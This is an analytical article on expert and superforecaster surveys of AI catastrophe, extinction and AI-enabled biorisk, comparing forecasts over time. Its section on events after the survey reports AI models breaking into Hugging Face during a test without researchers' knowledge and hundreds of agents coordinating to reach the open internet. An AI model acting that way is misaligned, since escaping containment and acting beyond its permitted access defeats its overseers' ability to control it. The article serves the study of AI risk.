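In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked panellists for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause and of one directly caused by AI. It kept the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. It asked for forecasts with no assumption about AI progress, and for others that assumed slow or rapid progress by 2030.

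The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) summary of the wave gives the experts' answers for slow and rapid progress, and FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their answers with no assumption about the pace of progress. The superforecasters' medians come from *Bloomberg*, an account of a Bloomberg article on the Greek news site insider.gr. Its figures for experts match FRI's, so its figures for superforecasters are probably right.

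| Median probability of AI catastrophe | Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, XPT, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, XPT, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP, 2026 | None | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

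FRI describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the risk is more than twelve times higher. It is still only 1% with rapid progress, perhaps because AI that matches the best humans might not exist until shortly before the 2030 deadline.

The experts' answers for rapid progress also suggest that they think the first decades would be the most dangerous. Their median rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050 (0.2 points a year) and by five points between 2050 and 2100 (0.1 points a year). A forecaster might expect the yearly risk to fall if they think people will have learned to control very capable AI after living with it for 20 years.

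According to insider.gr, the superforecasters' and experts' estimates both roughly doubled when FRI told them to assume rapid AI progress. That would put the median superforecaster at about 5% by 2100, half the experts' figure.

Panellists with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether deaths would ever reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose safeguards before anything so large could happen. The routes to catastrophe that panellists mentioned included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI escalates, and an AI that escapes human control. One of the less worried panellists thought that deaths on this scale would probably depend on human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role.

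### Does the table show a change of mind?

Taken at face value, the table shows experts becoming less worried. Their 2026 medians for 2050 and 2100 are less than half the 2022 ones. Even when told to assume rapid progress, with far more capable AI by 2030, LEAP's experts gave 10% by 2100, slightly below the 12% that the XPT's experts gave without that assumption. In 2022 the median AI expert didn't expect a system that could pass four fairly modest tests until 2046. So LEAP's experts, as a group, must think that AI of a given ability is less dangerous than the XPT's experts thought.

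The XPT's experts and LEAP's experts are different groups of people, so their estimates could be expected to differ. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. LEAP's experts are a broader group, and many of them may never have thought a catastrophe likely. Some may have become more worried since 2022 and still give a lower figure than the XPT's experts did.

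FRI also asked the question in LEAP without team debates like the XPT's. The XPT's background notes listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. People who are unsure of a probability tend to stay close to numbers they have just seen, so people with the same beliefs could give different answers after reading different notes.

The comparison is better for superforecasters because they came mostly from the same pool in both studies. Their medians for 2050 and 2100 are slightly higher in 2026, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If most superforecasters had become several times more worried about this century, the median would probably have risen much more. Modest increases, or large increases among a minority, would be hard to see.

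The superforecasters' median for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. The XPT's forecast covered just over eight years and LEAP's only about four and a half, so the implied risk per year is about 18 times higher. Superforecasters may be responding to AI systems that are far more capable than they had expected by now. The rise may also reflect how people report very small probabilities. Someone filling in a survey quickly might enter 0.1% to mean "almost certainly not", whereas someone who has spent months on the question might enter 0.01% or 0.0001%. The increase is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it has almost no effect on the forecast for 2100.

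### Has anyone asked about extinction again?

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 doesn't list a question about extinction. The closest thing to a repeat forecast is from a survey at the end of the XPT, between November 2022 and February 2023. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% in that survey, about 40% lower than their median of 0.38% in the tournament.

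Most of the same superforecasters answered both times, and the only major AI news in between was the release of ChatGPT, which gave little reason to think AI less dangerous. The fall in their median probably came from the survey's setting, which had no teams or accuracy prizes, or from differences in who answered. If a change of setting can lower a median by two-fifths within a few months, it could also explain much of the gap between the experts' 12% and 5%.

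FRI asked seven superforecasters about extinction in both 2023 and early 2024 for the *Conditional Trees* study, and two of them raised their estimates. These seven weren't typical of superforecasters, because FRI had chosen them for their scepticism, and people selected for having low estimates are more likely to move up than down when asked again. An XPT participant who had put the chance of AI extinction much higher, at 22%, during the tournament commented after FRI published the results that a figure in the 30s now seemed right. Nobody knows how common such changes were among the other participants.

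The 2026 catastrophe figures can be converted into an extinction estimate only by assuming that the ratio between the two risks hasn't changed since the XPT. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times their median for extinction. Dividing the 2026 catastrophe figure of 2.4% by 5.6 gives 0.43%, close to the XPT extinction median of 0.38%. But the ratio may have changed. Superforecasters in 2022 doubted that an AI would bother to reach people in remote places. Someone who still holds that view but has become more worried about AI-designed pathogens would raise their catastrophe estimate and barely change their extinction estimate. Someone who now thinks AI systems are more likely to act against human wishes might raise both.

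Some critics would say that repeating the question would tell us little anyway. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, argues that estimates of existential risk don't come from any validated model or method, and that they "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. He thinks putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and objects specifically to probabilities of existential risk.

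This is a strong argument against basing a law on the difference between 0.38% and 3%, but a weaker one against asking the same people twice. A superforecaster who moves from 0.1% to 1% may be guessing both times, but has still become more worried and could explain why. The essay's argument does apply to the comparison in the table, because two groups who are guessing can give different medians for reasons unrelated to AI.

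### How much catastrophic risk do experts attribute to AI?

FRI calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk of catastrophe by 2100. The median share was about 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. With no assumption about progress, the experts' median probabilities of catastrophe were 5% from AI and 10% from any cause, which suggests a share of about half. This better represents the experts' overall view, because the 67% applies only if progress is rapid, and most of them gave that less than a 50% chance.

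The medians also give a rough idea of how much risk the experts saw from everything else:

| Assumed AI progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | About 6.7% | About 4.7 points |
| None | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Rapid | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

(The 6.7% is an estimate, from dividing 2% by the 30% share. Subtracting one median from another is only approximate.)

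The difference is about five points in every row, so the experts seem to think AI adds a danger without much changing the others. They could have expected rapid progress to make other disasters less likely, for example by speeding up the response to a natural pandemic. In Wave 10, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts did expect large health benefits, forecasting 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Perhaps they think better medicine would do little to prevent a nuclear war, or that AI would make some non-AI disasters less likely and others more likely, by similar amounts.

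Panellists also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible disaster that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. This disagreement makes the comparison with 2022 even less certain. A forecaster who once counted an engineered pandemic as a biological risk might now count it as an AI catastrophe, because they assume its makers would use AI. Their estimate for AI would then rise even though they thought the pandemic no more likely than before.

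### Smaller disasters

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. FRI asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The threshold for deaths is low, since one airliner crash can kill far more than 50 people, but $100 billion is almost five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025.

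Both groups thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the 50% by each group's probability for 2050 gives an overall chance by 2035 of about 35% for superforecasters and 31% for experts. Panellists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

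Because an AI catastrophe would also pass this lower threshold, dividing the catastrophe forecast by the forecast for this threshold gives the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if an event of at least this size happens by then. That chance is about one in 80 for the median superforecaster (0.88% divided by 70%) and about one in 31 for the median expert. Superforecasters therefore expected AI to cause serious harm but thought it much less likely than experts did that the harm would grow into a catastrophe. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument in 2023 had a similar view.

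These figures also limit how much a smaller disaster should change a superforecaster's mind. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate said real harm would change their minds more than better test scores would. But LEAP's superforecasters already expected an AI-driven event of this size, so if they learned only that one would happen by 2050, they should raise their estimate of catastrophe by that date from 0.88% to about 1.3%. A disaster in 2027 could justify a larger increase, because they thought one was unlikely to come so soon. A disaster that showed AI systems deliberately causing harm could also justify one, since many of the disasters they had in mind were accidents.

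FRI's question about cybercrime will give an earlier indication of whether the panel underestimates harm. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. If losses kept growing at that rate, about 27% a year, they would reach around $87 billion by 2031. The median expert forecast $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which imply slower growth of 14% and 22% a year. With rapid progress, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more. The first check will be the FBI's figure for 2026, which the median expert forecast at $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

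Wave 9 also covered a political risk, the spread of authoritarian rule among the ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies only China and Russia among the ten as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progress is rapid. Panellists who expected more authoritarian countries argued that AI would improve surveillance and censorship.

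### What happened after the survey closed

Panellists answered before several of the year's most alarming AI events. They knew that Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model, and some took this as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

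FRI had just asked about a step similar to the order. The median expert and the median superforecaster had both given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. FRI decided that the order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Still, this similar step came years before 2030.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers then reported similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later found that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to gain access to the open internet. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The head of one of Anthropic's safety teams responded publicly that he saw a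 greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade.

The break-in is more relevant to the superforecasters' doubts than a benchmark score. Sceptics in 2023 had asked for real examples of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, and this was one, although it was far below FRI's threshold for a major harm event. The safety team leader's estimate is less informative about the panel, because people who choose to work on AI safety were probably already more worried.

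The Forecasting Research Institute has published one set of catastrophe forecasts since then, but the forecasters were AI systems. For its Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard launched in September, it asked four leading models for the probability of AI catastrophe and took the median. On 10 September, the median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

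These medians are higher than those of LEAP's experts and very close to the XPT experts' 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The July break-in may have raised them, but that can't be checked without forecasts from the same models before July. The XPT's results have also been public since 2023, so the models may be partly repeating numbers from their training data or from a web search. FRI argues that AI systems' recent scores on ForecastBench are some reason to trust their forecasts, but most ForecastBench questions resolve much sooner than 2050.

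## What happened when AI reached a biology threshold earlier than forecast?

The XPT and LEAP surveyed mostly different people, so comparing them can't show whether individual forecasters changed their minds about AI catastrophe. FRI's 2025 study of biological risk offered a better chance to track individual changes. FRI asked forecasters how much they would raise their estimate of the risk of an epidemic if AI passed a particular test, and AI passed it within months. FRI planned to ask the same people again, but it doesn't appear to have published a second round. A separate panel it surveyed later gave a median estimate no higher than the first panel's before AI passed the test.

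### What the forecasters said in advance

Between December 2024 and February 2025, FRI surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. About 59% of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and 78% had a doctorate. FRI chose the experts for their knowledge of biology, so they had no special advantage in predicting AI progress.

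FRI's main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. FRI then described 13 things AI might be able to do and asked the question again, supposing that tests in early 2026 showed AI could do them. One was to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

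| Assumption | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years, and at 1.5%, about once in 67. The safeguards would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models private and make them harder to trick into giving dangerous help. They would also require companies that make custom genetic material to check their customers and orders.

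The first two rows are consistent only if the experts thought AI was unlikely to pass the test by early 2026. If an expert with these views learned that AI had passed, and nothing else relevant had changed, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%.

Another analysis found a similar increase. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar medians but were highly uncertain. FRI helped run that review, so it isn't fully independent support.

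### When did AI pass the test?

Most of the experts expected AI to gain the abilities on FRI's list between 2030 and 2040. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median participant did not expect AI to match a group of top virologists on the virology test until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, released results showing that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. FRI thinks AI has probably also met a second threshold, on long written answers to questions about biological threats.

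Later models have done about as well as the best human teams. The newest ones score between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026), while three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took.

TIME covered FRI's study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had forecast the risk if AI passed the test, which most believed was years away, rather than the risk from any existing AI. The headline is accurate only if they would have given the same forecast after seeing the o3 result.

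### Did the forecasters raise their estimates?

FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would, and that this would take months. As of October 2026, FRI does not appear to have published this survey. It now updates forecasts of biological risk every week in its Automated AI Risk Outlook, but AI models make those forecasts.

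The closest thing to a follow-up is a survey FRI ran alongside a laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site. FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a human-caused outbreak was to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

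The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate before o3 passed the test. Active Site first approached FRI about the trial in August 2025, so this panel answered at least four months after the o3 result. The new question also covered more events, since an outbreak could count on cost alone. If forecasters had raised their estimates as much as the first panel said it would, the median should have been closer to 1.5%.

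This doesn't show that anyone broke their word, because the second panel was a separate sample. Its members also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter putting it at 1% or more. Some may not have heard about the o3 result.

Even someone who had answered both surveys could reasonably have kept their forecast below 1.5%. Forecasters who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 may have pictured a much more capable system than o3. When o3 passed, they could have concluded that the test was easier than they had thought, or that it measured less of what an attacker would need.

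Safeguards may also explain part of the difference. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened theirs in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The first panel's estimate with safeguards was only 0.4%, but that estimate assumed a law requiring companies that make genetic material to screen orders. TIME noted in 2025 that no law required this.

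### What did the laboratory trial change?

Active Site's trial allows a more direct test of updating, because FRI questioned the same people before and after they learned the result. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of basic tasks in molecular biology. Active Site randomly assigned them either to use the internet alone or to use the internet and AI models available in summer 2025. For some of the models, it had arranged for the biological safeguards to be removed. These are the shares of each group that completed all three core tasks, with the panel's forecasts:

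| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |

The first panel expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did, and the second greatly overestimated how useful AI would be in the laboratory. AI may have helped less than expected partly because beginners couldn't tell good advice from bad. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The newspaper also cites a study in which beginners using AI scored 28% on the virology test, about half what the newest models score alone, though the beginners may have used older models.

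The trial had too few successes to show that AI was useless. Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it, and a standard calculation from those numbers can't rule out that AI nearly tripled the success rate.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 panellists answered again, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. (Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates, but 26 of 65 is 40%.)

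The panellists' forecasts also became much more alike. Some panellists may have moved towards the group rather than responding to the trial, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

Here too, some panellists dropped out, so the right first median to compare with the second answers is the 0.3% for the 65 people who answered twice. Parry and colleagues give the first median for all 77 panellists as 0.3% in one place and 0.2% in another. If 0.2% is correct, losing the other 12 changed the median by as much as the trial's results did.

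FRI also asked how the panellists would respond to different results if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median panellist would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of the people using AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. By those estimates, a forecaster who had expected 27% and then saw 5% should cut their estimate by more than half, but the actual median fell by a third.

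The panel moved in the direction it said it would, though perhaps by less. The comparison is rough because the scale was for newer models and each figure is the median of a separate question. Nearly half of the panellists didn't change their estimates at all, which was reasonable for those who had already expected AI to be of little help.

The panel expected only slow improvement after that. Its median forecast was that 7% of people using AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Repeating the trial would be a better check on the panel than another test score, because the trial measures what beginners can do with AI's help. The forecasts may prove too low, as many of LEAP's benchmark forecasts have.

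### Did superforecasters and experts agree?

The two groups were closer on this subject than on AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute says the superforecasters' results in the first study were similar to the experts', though its headline figures cover only the experts.

The event in the biology study is much smaller and sooner than an AI catastrophe by 2100. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people in 2028 would have to kill thousands of times as many to count as a catastrophe in the XPT. Forecasters can estimate its likelihood partly from past outbreaks and laboratory accidents, without needing a view on whether AI will escape human control. The groups also agreed on one point about biology in 2022. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters and experts both thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or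 extinction.

Superforecasters and virologists disagreed more about the laboratory trial, and the superforecasters' forecasts were closer to the result. Much of their advantage came from predicting how few beginners would succeed without AI. Their median forecast for that group was 8%, close to the actual 6.6%, while the virologists' was 30%. The two groups differed much less on how much AI would help. Going by the medians, superforecasters expected it to raise the success rate by about eight percentage points and virologists by ten, but it made no measurable difference.

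The virologists may have forgotten how hard their techniques are for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and none of the group differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Of the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial were most accurate, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it, about half the whole panel's figure both times. Even among these 15, eight left their estimates unchanged.

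## How much should faster progress have raised their risk estimates?

When forecasters learn that AI is improving faster than they expected, how much they should raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on how much more dangerous they think fast progress is than slow progress. The increase doesn't have to be proportional to the change in pace. FRI asked forecasters about this in the survey at the end of the XPT and again in LEAP, and their answers allow a rough calculation of the increase.

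Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 2.13% to 2.4% between the two studies, an increase of about an eighth. Their 2022 answers could justify anything from a relative increase of a few per cent to nearly a tripling. The range is so wide because their 2022 forecasts about AGI were inconsistent.

### Adding up the scenarios

The total risk is each scenario's probability times the risk if that scenario happens, added up across all scenarios.

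In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A forecaster who agrees with both figures, thinks no other scenario is possible and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 40% after seeing new benchmark results, her estimate becomes 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%.

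She has doubled her probability of rapid progress, but her probability of catastrophe has risen by less than half. Each ten-point increase in her probability of rapid progress adds only 0.8 points to her probability of catastrophe, which would reach only 10% even if she were certain of rapid progress.

The two-scenario example leaves out moderate progress. If we treat the vote shares that experts predicted in Wave 1 (23% rapid, 28% slow and the rest moderate) as probabilities, the median expert's overall risk estimate of 5% implies a risk of about 4.4% under moderate progress. Someone who moves 20 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress should then raise their risk estimate by about 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 in the two-scenario example.

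Medians also don't combine the way one person's numbers do. Here are three imaginary panellists:

| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 3% | 4.2% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 2% | 4.2% |

Applying the rule to the medians gives 3.6%, but the median of the three totals is 4.2%.

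The Wave 9 figures show signs of this. With only two scenarios, the experts' medians for 2100 are consistent if rapid progress has a 37.5% chance, but their medians for 2050 require 25% and those for 2030 require 24%. The chance of rapid progress by 2030 can't depend on which year's catastrophe we ask about, so either the missing middle scenario or the use of medians must explain the difference.

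McCaslin and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their *Conditional Trees* study by showing each superforecaster the total risk their answers implied. Seven of them filled in a spreadsheet with probabilities for 16 scenarios, which had to add up to 100%, and the risk of extinction in each. But the researchers calculated the group's figure of 0.94% by averaging the probabilities and the risks separately before multiplying them, so it isn't the average of the seven totals.

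### What if AGI arrived by 2070?

The XPT didn't ask for conditional forecasts about AI extinction, but its follow-up survey did. When FRI told superforecasters to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, more than four times the 0.225% FRI reports for the same group without that assumption. The AI experts' median tripled under the same assumption, from 2% to 6%.

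Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying that by the 1% risk if AGI arrives gives 0.13 percentage points, more than half of their total risk. The other 0.095 points come from the 87% of cases in which AGI hasn't arrived by then, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those cases. For the AI experts, who gave AGI a 20% chance, the same calculation gives a risk of 1% if AGI hasn't arrived.

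With these figures we can work out what each group should say if it comes to think AGI by 2070 more likely and changes nothing else:

| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters' extinction risk | AI experts' extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| As in the survey (13% and 20%) | 0.225% | 2% |
| 40% | 0.47% | 3% |
| 60% | 0.64% | 4% |
| 100% | 1% | 6% |

Becoming certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore justify superforecasters raising their extinction estimate from 0.225% to at most 1%, half the AI experts' starting estimate. If both groups became certain, the experts' estimate would be six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before, so agreement about when AGI will arrive would leave most of the disagreement about extinction in place.

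This ceiling is a little too low for someone who expects AGI very soon, because "by 2070" covers arrival in 2035 as well as in 2069. If AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, an increase of about 0.02 points per year. At that rate, someone who had expected AGI in 2060 and now expects it in 2035 would raise her estimate for 2100 from 1% to about 1.5%, to account for 25 more years of exposure.

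The wording of the question may make the ceiling too high. FRI asked for the probability of human extinction if AGI arrived, without saying that AI had to be the cause. Superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at about 1%, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone who read the question literally and thought AGI made no difference would also have answered 1%. We don't know how many people read it that way, but the answers of any who did would make AGI look more important to superforecasters than it was.

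### Which forecast of AGI should we start from?

In the tournament, superforecasters' answers about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists had implied a roughly 42% chance by 2070, compared with 13% in the survey.

The two figures can't both describe the same belief. A person's total risk includes the risk from AGI, so it must be at least the chance of AGI multiplied by the risk if AGI arrives. McCaslin and colleagues built this rule into their survey and asked people to revise any answers that broke it. With a 42% chance of AGI and a 1% risk if it arrives, the total has to be at least 0.42%, but the superforecasters' figure was 0.225%. Hadshar notes that forecasters gave later dates when FRI asked about AGI directly, though different definitions probably explain some of the gap.

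This choice greatly affects how far superforecasters should have moved by 2026. If we start from the Bostrom question, the probability of AGI this century rose only from 74.8% in 2022 to 80% in the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 8. Even if all the risk of catastrophe came from AGI, that would raise the superforecasters' estimate only from 2.13% to about 2.3%, very close to the 2.4% they gave in Wave 9.

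The change is much larger if we start from the survey. If superforecasters' dates have the same spread as the experts', they now put the chance of AGI by the mid-2060s at about 60%. Based on the table, their estimate of extinction risk should then have nearly tripled. If their estimate of catastrophe risk rose in proportion, it would be about 6%, so 2.4% would be much too low.

The two calculations are biased in opposite directions. The 2026 definition covers only non-physical work, which accounts for part of the jump from 13% to 60%, so 6% is too high. The Bostrom calculation includes only whether AGI arrives this century, but superforecasters now also seem to expect it sooner, which leaves more time for something to go wrong before 2100, so 2.3% is too low. A consistent superforecaster would probably have ended up somewhere in between, but these data aren't enough to determine where.

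### Why a small revision could be coherent

In July 2023, Alexander already expected small revisions. He argued that people had mainly learned since the XPT that AI might come sooner, but that most participants already thought AGI would arrive by 2100. They disagreed about whether it would then cause a catastrophe, and an earlier arrival date wouldn't resolve that disagreement. He also guessed that superforecasters saw only about an even chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would follow AGI, so many of their doubts could remain even if AGI arrived early.

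Alexander doesn't think the superforecasters' estimates were right. After reading the XPT's results, he lowered his own probability of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. But a small revision can be consistent with someone's other beliefs even if their original estimate was wrong.

FRI's report on the tournament similarly said that superforecasters' doubts about AI risk didn't mainly come from expecting technical progress to slow. The two groups gave nearly the same forecasts of AI's 2030 scores on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

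On average, the sceptical superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave a 53% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and said in advance that reaching that point would not by itself change their estimate of extinction risk. Given that 53% chance, they could consistently have said that it would multiply their estimate by up to about 1.9, because their estimate already included the risk in the roughly half of futures where it happens. The four concerned experts who answered the question put the factor at 1.4.

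The experts reacted much more strongly to faster progress combined with neglect of safety. One question asked about a scenario with heavy spending on computing power, agreement among experts that aligning AI is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety. The five experts who answered said this would multiply their risk estimates by 4.2 on average, compared with 1.3 for the superforecasters.

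Most of the extinction risk that superforecasters estimated comes from unlikely scenarios. They gave a 2.8% chance that AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people without an effective response and that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible. They gave a 6.2% chance of extinction if both happened. Multiplying the two gives about 0.17%, nearly a fifth of their total estimate. Faster progress on benchmarks should change that estimate only if it makes scenarios like this more likely.

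A survey of a different group suggests why faster progress may not raise people's estimates of risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those he contacted. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool its makers can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Respondents rated the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics averaged 2.9. Someone who is sure that AI can always be turned off has little reason to worry more when progress speeds up.

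But 42% of Field's respondents also agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If these people now expect AGI within 20 years, they have lost one of their reasons for not worrying, and we should expect their risk estimates to rise.

### Why the revision could be too small

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and was more worried about AI than most, thought the speed of AI progress had mattered to his colleagues. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says many of them suspected recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people predicted, and presumed that whoever forecasts the biggest effects is usually wrong. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century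 was about how powerful it would become.

If he is right, evidence that AI is powerful should have closed much of the gap. Halving the gap between the XPT's two medians for catastrophe, on a logarithmic scale, would have raised the superforecasters' median from 2.13% to about 5%. This is only a rough conversion of a guess about AI's impact into an estimate of risk.

McCluskey replied to FRI's point about benchmarks that the two sides read the same scores differently, one seeing systems tuned for narrow tasks and the other seeing signs of general intelligence. Two forecasters could therefore agree about a test score in 2030 and still disagree about how capable AI would be. If so, evidence that AI can do many kinds of real work should move a sceptic more than another high score does.

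Alexander raised the objection to his own argument that faster progress is itself dangerous, because it leaves researchers less time to work out how to align AGI. He doubted that people who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% were reasoning this way. Some of them now seem to be, since even the less worried panellists in Wave 9 thought fast progress was more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt.

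He also compared the XPT with Metaculus, a public forecasting site where users' estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. He calculated that superforecasters would have been at about 5% if they had raised their estimate by the same factor. That is twice what LEAP's superforecasters estimated three years later, after much more progress. However, anyone can join Metaculus, and people who joined after ChatGPT's release may have been more worried than existing users. Alexander thought the site was especially popular with people concerned about existential risk.

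Both arguments suggest an estimate of about 5%, which is also roughly what LEAP's superforecasters gave when told to assume rapid progress. Expecting faster progress could therefore raise their estimate to 5% on its own only if they became almost certain that progress will be rapid. A critic who thinks 2.4% is too low has to show that they underrate the chance of rapid progress or the danger if it comes. The first is plausible, given how often their forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low. Two rounds of debate failed to settle the disagreement about the second.

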